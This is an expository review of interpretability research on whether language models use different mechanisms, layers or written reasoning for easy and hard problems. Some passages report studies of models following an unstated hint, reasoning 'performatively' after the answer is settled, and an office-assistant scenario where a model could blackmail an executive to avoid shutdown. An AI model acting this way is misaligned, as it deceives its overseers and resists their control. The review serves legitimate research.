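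*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a reason why harder problems might not use more layers. It argues that most layers work like an ensemble, in which many similar estimates average out one another's errors. These layers don't build on one another's results, so using more of them wouldn't give the model more steps for solving a harder problem.

### Chains of family relations

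*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the depth a model uses can vary with difficulty. The study used short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". The stories contained two to ten relations, with 100 stories for each number, and every answer was a single token. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Phi-4 (14 billion parameters).

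In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task.

A model can reach an answer at an earlier layer without using fewer steps. For example, the same layers might gradually raise the score of "daughter" in every story, but faster in the easy ones. "Daughter" would then overtake the other answers sooner in an easy story, even though the model did the same work in the same layers.

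Curth and colleagues therefore also used patching. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original internal values at one position and layer at a time. When restoring the values at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other positions. In longer stories, this generally happened in earlier layers. The information also tended to reach the end of the prompt in earlier layers, but not in stories with a wider variety of relations. So the pretrained models seem to start combining relations in earlier layers when a story has more of them, but this doesn't show that they need later layers to finish.

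The extra text could also cause the earlier start. These stories didn't include the filler that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to separate the effect of list length from that of text length.

The number of relations is an imperfect measure of difficulty too. In one five-relation story, the first three relations show that Jim is Kenneth's grandson. The last two are that Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. Juan is therefore also Kenneth's grandson, so the last two relations don't change the answer.

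The use of more layers for longer stories was clearer in models trained on the task. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or making limited changes to only the attention weights. When all the weights were updated, the right answer emerged in later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models, but with limited changes it emerged at about the same depth for every length. Patching showed that both kinds of model combined relations over more layers when the chain was longer.

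The models with limited changes also handled stories of 11 to 15 relations, while the others got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had learned to use all their layers for the shorter stories and had none left for the longer ones. But the family trees had only three generations, so the longest stories contained more brothers and sisters and may have allowed shortcuts.

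Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly didn't have this effect. So transformers can learn to use more depth for harder problems, but ordinary training on text seems to produce this only weakly.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure depth in different ways. The depth score measures how much a layer influences later text, the switch from erasing to strengthening describes what layers do to the residual stream, and the family stories show the layer at which one answer becomes readable at one position. A model could reach an easy answer three layers sooner without changing the other two measures much. Curth and colleagues point out that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. A worked solution to a hard problem contains many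 easy tokens, such as commas and repeated numbers, and averaging over them can hide the few tokens that need more layers.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a trained version of the logit lens and found that punctuation and words such as "the" emerged in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token took more layers to emerge than the rest.

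Gupta and colleagues call this complexity-driven depth use, but word frequency explains part of it. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens. A model that predicts "the" by default will often be right in the early layers without using the context. "City" is also easy to predict after "New York". Furthermore, these results compare kinds of token, not easier and harder versions of one task.

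How a researcher scores answers can also change which layers look important. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found large differences between scoring a model by the probabilities it gives to set answers and letting it write its own. For these reasons, the family stories are better evidence than the flat averages, but they cover only one task, and the effect in pretrained models is modest.

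### Heads for easy and hard problems

The second hypothesis is that a model uses certain attention heads for hard problems. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict people's difficulty ratings for maths problems from the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the question. To find the heads behind this signal, they kept one final-layer head at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how far its output pointed in the probe's "difficult" direction. They then compared these measurements between problems rated 9 and problems rated 3.

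In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. Lee and colleagues call them easy-mode and hard-mode heads. They multiplied the output of one group by 0.1 and that of the other by 2.0, which changed the probe's average estimate:

| Human rating | No change | Easy-mode × 2.0, hard-mode × 0.1 | Easy-mode × 0.1, hard-mode × 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
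| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

This result is close to circular. The researchers chose the heads because their outputs moved the probe's estimate, so strengthening or weakening those outputs should move it again.

Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with separate problems for choosing the heads and for checking them, and with a newly trained probe. In Qwen, making hard problems look easier lowered the new probe's estimate by 0.135, but applying the same treatment to randomly chosen control heads lowered it by 0.370. Making easy problems look harder should have raised the estimate, but lowered it by 0.045. Lee and colleagues write that the control heads had much weaker or opposite effects, but this isn't true of Qwen, the model in which they had named the easy-mode and hard-mode heads. The chosen heads did better in a version of Qwen trained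 on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, although the controls sometimes had a larger effect there too. Llama-3.1-8B had no clear pattern of easy-mode and hard-mode heads.

Changing the heads also affected the length of Qwen's answers. When Lee and colleagues made problems rated 3 look harder to Qwen, its average answer fell from 809 tokens to 692. They suggest that the model cuts its answers short when it classifies a problem as hard. But in another of their tests, making hard problems look easier also shortened the answers, by 108 tokens. Answer length doesn't show whether these heads help solve the problem.

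### Registering difficulty and using it

Hard problems tend to come from particular topics and to contain more text and rarer symbols. An attention head that responds to any of these features will help a probe predict difficulty, even if the model solves hard problems with other components. In Qwen, the probe's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.846 to 0.100 when Lee and colleagues controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token. The probe still ranked problems moderately well within subjects on another maths benchmark, so it detects more than topic.

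Because these heads are in the final layer, no later layer or other position can use their output, so it affects only the choice of the next token. They could influence the solution through the words the model writes, but they can't supply an intermediate result to another head.

Probes can predict a problem's difficulty from a model's activations well before the final layer. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 maths problems into 20 languages and trained probes to predict how often people had solved them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes worked best around layer 30 when tested in the language they were trained on, and around layer 16 when tested in another language. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the wording of one language, but the probes could still be using the topic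 and the numbers, which translation preserves. Civelli and colleagues also caution that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Removing information that probes can read from a model can have little effect on its answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used probes to predict whether models would answer a question correctly. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time on others, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the information that such probes use, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. However, the probes were only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, so there may have been little information to remove.

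To show that some attention heads matter specifically for hard problems, a researcher would have to switch them off and find that accuracy falls mainly on hard problems. Even that result could mislead, because a model usually has less margin for error on a hard problem, so damage to almost any useful head may reduce accuracy more there. The researcher would also need to switch off other heads that are just as important on easy problems, and to use hard and easy problems on the same topic.

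### Reasoning and memory

A model could also have a general signal that determines which mechanism it uses. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the average residual stream at the last token of questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that need memory:

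r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

The reasoning questions included grade-school maths, and the memory questions included facts about people and places. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question needed, and Hong and colleagues split the questions at a score of 0.5.

Adding some of r to the residual stream improved most results on reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved most results on memory questions. The gains varied widely. On the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma2-9B but only from 20.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-7B. The direction therefore affects the answers and is not just a signal that a probe can read.

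But the two sets of questions also differ in subject matter. "What is (5 + 2) × 3?" contains numbers and requires a calculation, while "What is the capital of the USA?" does neither. The direction might represent "this is a calculation question", and adding it might make the model more likely to start calculating. Hong and colleagues respond that the direction separates reasoning from memory questions across subjects and languages. That rules out a signal for one subject or language, but the direction could still be a signal for numbers and calculation, since many reasoning questions involve them.

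The direction doesn't measure difficulty either, since a reasoning question can be easy, like the sum above, and a memory question can be hard, like where an obscure politician was born.

One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to holding subject matter fixed. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with details such as the numbers changed. Subtracting r lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small subtraction slightly improved it. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and partly answered them from memory, but had to reason about the new versions.

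This could mean that the models solve the two variants of the task by different mechanisms. The difference would then depend on familiarity, since changing the numbers adds no steps. Alternatively, the models may solve both variants in the same way but prefer the right answer only narrowly on the new versions, so that the same disturbance overturns more of their answers.

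## Moving sentences of written reasoning between prompts

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can perform more steps of computation by writing down intermediate results. Every new token passes through all the layers again, and attention heads can use anything the model has already written. A model might therefore solve an easy problem internally before it writes a word, but solve a harder version partly through its chain of thought, which would be a difference in mechanism. Researchers can look for this difference by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

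### Reasoning written under a hint

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

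They then transplanted the sentences of each chain of thought:

1. Cut the chain of thought after its first sentence.
2. Place that sentence under the same question without the hint, as if the model had just written it there.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

In an invented example, a model on a prompt without the hint chooses B in 20 of 100 runs with no transplanted sentences, in 35 after ten, and in 60 after twenty. Because the prompt contains no hint, the transplanted sentences must have caused the increase.

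The real transplants reliably made the hinted answer more common. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it, and the unhinted model didn't immediately reject the reasoning. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack, and the model still reasons its way to the answer. Alternatively, the model may pick the hinted answer first and then write a justification for it. A good justification would also influence a model that hadn't seen the hint, so the transplants can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

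Every chain of thought chosen for transplanting ended in the hinted answer, so its text would have led towards that answer whatever had prompted it. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the pattern comes from the hint.

### Text compared with activations

Macar and colleagues compare their method to activation patching, but text carries much less information than activations. A patched vector can include information that the model never writes down, such as "the professor chose B" held in the residual stream of a hinted run. Transplanting a sentence moves only its words, and the model computes new activations for them under the new prompt. In an ordinary hinted run, the hint can affect the answer through the words the model writes or directly, because the model can still read the hint when it answers. Transplanting sentences is therefore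 useful for separating these two routes.

The model may also generate text that casts doubt on a transplanted sentence, continue without using it, or work out the answer again from the problem, which is still in the prompt. These responses may be more likely if the sentence looks out of place.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of four models. Each model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context changed the blackmail rate only slightly. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled the model's own reasoning at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. In the next stretch of reasoning, the model did not react to 27.6% of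 the sentences taken from the same model in a different context, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

The results for maths problems were less consistent. The model showed no reaction to 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. Foreign text therefore doesn't always have less influence. The text in the hint transplants is also only mildly foreign, because it came from the same model answering the same question.

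Models are poor at reporting when their reasoning has been altered. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought from four large open models and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at telling altered reasoning from unaltered was mostly just modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half or substituted another model's reasoning. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

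When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, however, the models could point to it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. A model could also react to odd text without reporting it, so these results don't guarantee that it treats a transplant as its own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that did object. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word "bread" after researchers put it into its reply, but accepted the word as intended when they also added a vector for "bread" to its activations before that word. A text transplant doesn't supply the activations that would normally precede the text.

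### Finding the sentences that matter

Transplanting the opening of a chain of thought measures the combined effect of the sentences in that opening. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) developed ways to measure the effect of a single sentence, using the same 14-billion-parameter model. It used ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

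Their main method is resampling. The model continues 100 times from just after a sentence S, and 100 times from just before it, where it can write something else. The researchers keep the second kind of continuation only if the replacement sentence differs enough in meaning from S. The importance of S is then

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

Here p is the distribution of final answers, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if replacing S does not change the distribution of final answers.

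In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes three binary digits and each of the other four digits takes four. The model's reasoning began by counting four for every digit, which gives 20. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. An older test, in which the reasoning is cut short and the model must answer immediately, didn't detect the importance of this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across the problems, sentences where the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those where it calculated.

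Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's importance if the model writes the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure that counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

The second method, attention suppression, stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This captures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through sentences in between. The two measures were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.20 across all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression puts the model into states that don't normally occur.

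The study also found "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly those used for planning, checking or reconsidering. Switching these heads off lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads did. If harder problems depend more on written plans, the difference might show up in receiver heads, but the study included no easy problems for comparison.

Resampling alone would be a poor way to make that comparison. If the model gets an easy problem right in 99 of 100 continuations whatever it writes next, every sentence scores close to zero. Those scores could mean that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, or that the model writes equivalent reasoning each time.

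### Exchanging activations at sentence boundaries

Researchers can also move a sentence's activations instead of its words. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, did this with three small models: GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. They fine-tuned the models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules. The sentences came from the prompt, not from reasoning the models had written.

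The researchers used one prompt that begins "Dave is nice." and another that begins "Ben is purple." They replaced the activations at the first full stop of the Dave prompt with those from the Ben prompt, one layer at a time, and asked "Is Ben purple?" If the full stop holds a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as though it had read about Ben. They also swapped the activations of the whole first sentence except its full stop.

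In DeepSeek-Coder, exchanging the full stop produced the expected answer just over 20% of the time in the earliest layers, about 60% in layer 4 and about 20% afterwards. GPT-2 small also peaked at layer 4. In both models, exchanging the whole sentence worked well in the early layers and lost most of its effect at about the same depth. This suggests information about the sentence moves to its full stop around layer 4 and then moves on. In Gemma, exchanging the full stop had little effect at any layer, so a sentence boundary isn't a reliable place to intervene in every model.

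Chauhan and colleagues also compared two kinds of rule by swapping one word's activations. With "if ... then" rules, swapping the activations of the conclusion word gave the expected answer about 50% of the time in GPT-2's first layer but only about 5% by layer 6. With "all ... are" rules, the rate stayed at about 40% or higher in every layer of all three models. They take this to mean that the models keep returning to "all ... are" rules, and speculate from a further test that "if ... then" rules are harder for the models.

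The steady 40% may just be how often the model gives the expected answer without any exchange, which is plausible with only three possible answers. After the last layer, no attention head remains to carry the exchanged value to the position where the model answers, so if the rate is still 40% there, the exchange is probably not the cause. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of rule use different mechanisms, and even weaker evidence about difficulty.

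### Answers settled before the reasoning

Easy and hard questions do differ in how early a model's answer becomes predictable. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared MMLU with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and tried to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning in three ways:

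- A probe read the answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option. This test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast the accuracy of each internal method and that of the monitor rose over the course of the reasoning. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable inside the model at the same pace as in its text:

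| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is settled. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had assigned the final answer a probability above 90% since the first step. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others.

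Forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, so the probe's training on MMLU questions probably doesn't explain it. A more serious problem is that the two benchmarks aren't variants of one task. MMLU mostly tests recall and GPQA-Diamond mostly tests multi-step reasoning, so the contrast may reflect the kind of question rather than its difficulty.

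A comparison of model sizes partly addresses this, because it keeps the questions fixed. On MMLU, the probe could decode the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The same questions therefore seem to require more written reasoning when they are harder for the model. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so the trend wasn't smooth. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise attributes the gains from larger models mainly to problems they have effectively solved before the response begins, rather than to more frequent recoveries partway through.

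An answer that can be read early isn't necessarily the source of the final answer. The model might reach the same option again through its written reasoning, and either route would be enough. In a different setting, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an early signal affects a model's decision to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. An early signal can therefore influence a decision, but the range is too wide to assume that it always does.

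### Corrupting one step

Putting a mistake into the written reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a number or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Then they deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, it had ignored or corrected the mistake.

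They used grade-school maths (GSM8K), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
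| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Within each model, mistakes did more damage on the benchmarks where accuracy was lower. This holds even for the DeepSeek model, which was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu describe it as an exception because mistakes did less damage on MMLU. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models, since the DeepSeek model had the lowest accuracy on BBH but was still the least affected, probably because its training encouraged it to check its work.

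The kind of corruption also differed between benchmarks, so Jia and Mu applied both kinds to GSM8K and to a BBH task of multistep arithmetic. In Gemma, changing a number led to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on the harder arithmetic, while false claims did so in 6.5% and 18.6%. Both kinds caused more errors on the harder task, but the gap between the two kinds on that task was 46 points, far larger than the 12-point gap between the tasks for false claims. Their statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty, which is hard to accept given these four results.

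They consider the comparison between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because all the questions have four options and they applied the same kinds of corruption to all of them. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. However, the comparison does not control for subject matter.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the inserted mistake. If the model can only just solve a problem, any disturbance may make it fail. Jia and Mu take it as evidence against this explanation that making the numerical changes larger or smaller altered the results by at most 4 points, but we would expect the same if any disturbance were enough to cause failure. Their better evidence is that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words than continuations that ignored the mistake.

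Human annotators confirmed the order of the benchmarks but found a smaller gap between them. In a random sample, they judged that the mistake had carried through in 24% of continuations for BBH, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The automatic labels gave 44% for BBH.

Together with *Reasoning Theater*, these results suggest that a model can reach an answer by two routes, either directly from the question through its layers or through the reasoning it writes. As a problem gets harder for the model, the direct route seems to become less reliable and the written reasoning more influential. Neither experiment identifies the components behind either route.

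### Transplants between easy and hard versions

The obvious next test is to move sentences between an easy and a hard version of one problem. A limited search found no published experiment that does this. The following pair of problems shows how it could work:

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nora has 4 boxes of 6 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left? | Nora has 5 boxes of 6 pens. She gives away 5 pens, buys as many again as she has left, and then loses 7. How many are left? |
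| Right answer | 19 | 43 |
| Matched sentence | "So Nora starts with 24 pens." | "So Nora starts with 30 pens." |
| Answer if the model follows the other version's sentence | 25 | 31 |

The researcher would swap the matching sentences between the easy and hard versions, delete the rest of the reasoning and sample 100 continuations. As in an interchange intervention, a model that follows the swapped sentence should give a specific wrong answer, so random mistakes wouldn't count as evidence that it followed the text. The two sentences have the same form and report the same kind of multiplication, so if the model follows the swapped sentence in the hard version but corrects it in the easy one, the difference can't come from that step being harder to check.

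The researcher needs to move sentences both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard problems to easy ones, because a sentence might influence the model for reasons unrelated to the prompt it is moved into. The researcher should also swap sentences between two easy problems with different numbers, and between two hard ones, to measure how often the model follows a wrong number when the source and destination are equally difficult.

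As a control, an irrelevant sentence of equal length, such as "The pens have blue caps", would go in the same place. If it lowers accuracy on the hard version as much as the transplant does, the hard version is just easier to disrupt. But Napa and colleagues found that models often detect irrelevant steps, so a second control should stay on topic without changing the answer, such as the corresponding sentence from another run of the same version. Such controls could follow *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026), which studies diffusion language models. These models fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The paper transplants reasoning based on the same evidence, opposite evidence or no evidence, and adds a version with the words shuffled and one with the reasoning masked.

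The sentence's position also needs to match. Jia and Mu found that mistakes led to wrong answers 19.7% of the time with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. In Nora's hard problem, the extra steps all come after the transplanted sentence, so it has more chances to affect the answer. Half of the hard versions should therefore put their extra steps before the transplanted sentence.

Finally, the researcher has to check that the hard version is harder for the model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest opening of the chain of thought that the model needs to answer correctly. That measure would be a poor choice here because harder problems would, by definition, depend more on written reasoning. The number of steps and the model's accuracy without written reasoning would be better measures.

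## Unusual inputs and unusual activations as rival explanations

Making a problem harder usually changes more than the number of steps, and three side effects can make it look as if the model has switched to another mechanism. First, hard prompts are rarer in training text than easy ones. Second, experiments on a model's internals can create activations that the model never produces by itself. Both are forms of distribution shift, meaning inputs or activations unlike the model's usual ones. Third, the usual scores become unstable when a model barely prefers the right answer. This often happens alongside distribution shift, because models tend to be less sure of unfamiliar prompts.

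### Rare prompts

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers. A model may have seen most of the short sums in training, but only a tiny fraction of the long ones. It could therefore recall short sums and work out long ones, much as Hong and colleagues suggest for old and new versions of grade-school maths problems. The difference in mechanism would then be caused by familiarity rather than the number of digits.

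Language models are clearly more accurate on familiar inputs. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) reports that GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model, did better on arithmetic questions when a number in them was common in its training text, especially in multiplication. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models used in the copying study, tracked the same link through training and found it mainly in larger models. Both papers measured accuracy, so their results don't show that rare numbers change the mechanism. In the copying study, rare words changed the circuits but apparently not what those circuits computed.

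Comparing sums of the same length can separate the effect of familiarity from that of size. 1998 + 2015 and 3786 + 4629 both have four-digit numbers and three carries, but 1998 and 2015 are also years, so they appear much more often in text. If the circuits for common and rare numbers differ as much as those for short and long sums, familiarity alone could explain the difference between short and long sums. The numbers should also split into tokens the same way. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenization and frequency among the effects to control for when comparing numeric answers.

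### When the model barely prefers the right answer

A small margin makes the scores of single components unstable in the same way as faithfulness scores, because researchers usually report the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD stands for the logit difference. Suppose that restoring one head adds 0.6 to the logit difference on an easy prompt and on a hard one (the numbers are invented):

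| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Corrupted run | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Corrupted run with the head restored | −3.4 | 0.3 |
| Absolute effect | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Normalised effect | 0.6 / 8.0 = 7.5% | 0.6 / 0.6 = 100% |

The head contributes the same amount in both cases, but it seems minor on the easy prompt and decisive on the hard one. A researcher who kept only heads above 10% would include it in the circuit for the hard prompt but not the easy one.

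Averaging the shares across prompts can make this worse. If the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 8.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, an effect of 0.6 on both gives shares of 7.5% and 600%, which average about 304%. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives about 15%.

Absolute effects can mislead too. If a hard variant halves the output of every head, all the absolute effects shrink even though the mechanism is the same, while the normalised effects do not change. The safest approach is to report both and to compare prompts on which the model has a similar margin.

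Measuring probability can also hide heads that suppress the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) show with IOI in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that suppresses that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03 on average. They missed one of the two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but found both with the logit difference. The 2024 study of Gemma's addition scored heads by probability, so it could easily have missed such heads.

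### Noise or swapped words

Zhang and Nanda mainly compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors for the original words. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.

They first looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was much weaker when they swapped words. When they varied the number of restored blocks, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. The informal 2022 experiment on reciting and recalling used noise in the same model, so its results about depth may partly depend on that choice.

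The two methods also identified different heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. With probability as the metric, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" identified three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, one of the three Name Movers and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads. Adding noise to the same word identified two S-Inhibition Heads, no Name Movers and one Duplicate Token Head.

The Name Movers' attention may explain this. On clean prompts, they gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. Swapping a name produces another ordinary IOI prompt, so the Name Movers behaved as usual, with the names' roles reversed. With noise, they divided their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only 49% of it after noise. The noise therefore disrupted later steps as well as removing the information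 about which name was repeated.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where possible, but call their explanation tentative. Swaps produced sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, so noise doesn't always give the stronger result.

The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. When they corrupted the two names in the first part of the prompt instead of the second "John", almost every technique found all three Name Movers.

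### Patches that open an unused route

Patching part of a vector can create an unusual value even when both prompts are ordinary. Suppose the normal values at some point in the model are pairs of numbers that lie inside or on a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

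Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can seem to find information in a place the model doesn't use. Their example is a tiny network that takes in a number x, stores three values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

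Now patch from a run with x = 7 into a run with x = 3, changing only the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂ equally:

1. The stored values are (7, 0, 7) and (3, 0, 3), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to (3, 0, 3) gives (5, 2, 3).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

The network now behaves as if its input were 7, which suggests that v carries the input. But the patch didn't change h₃, the only value that carries the input in an ordinary run. Instead, the patch activated h₂ through a difference in h₁.

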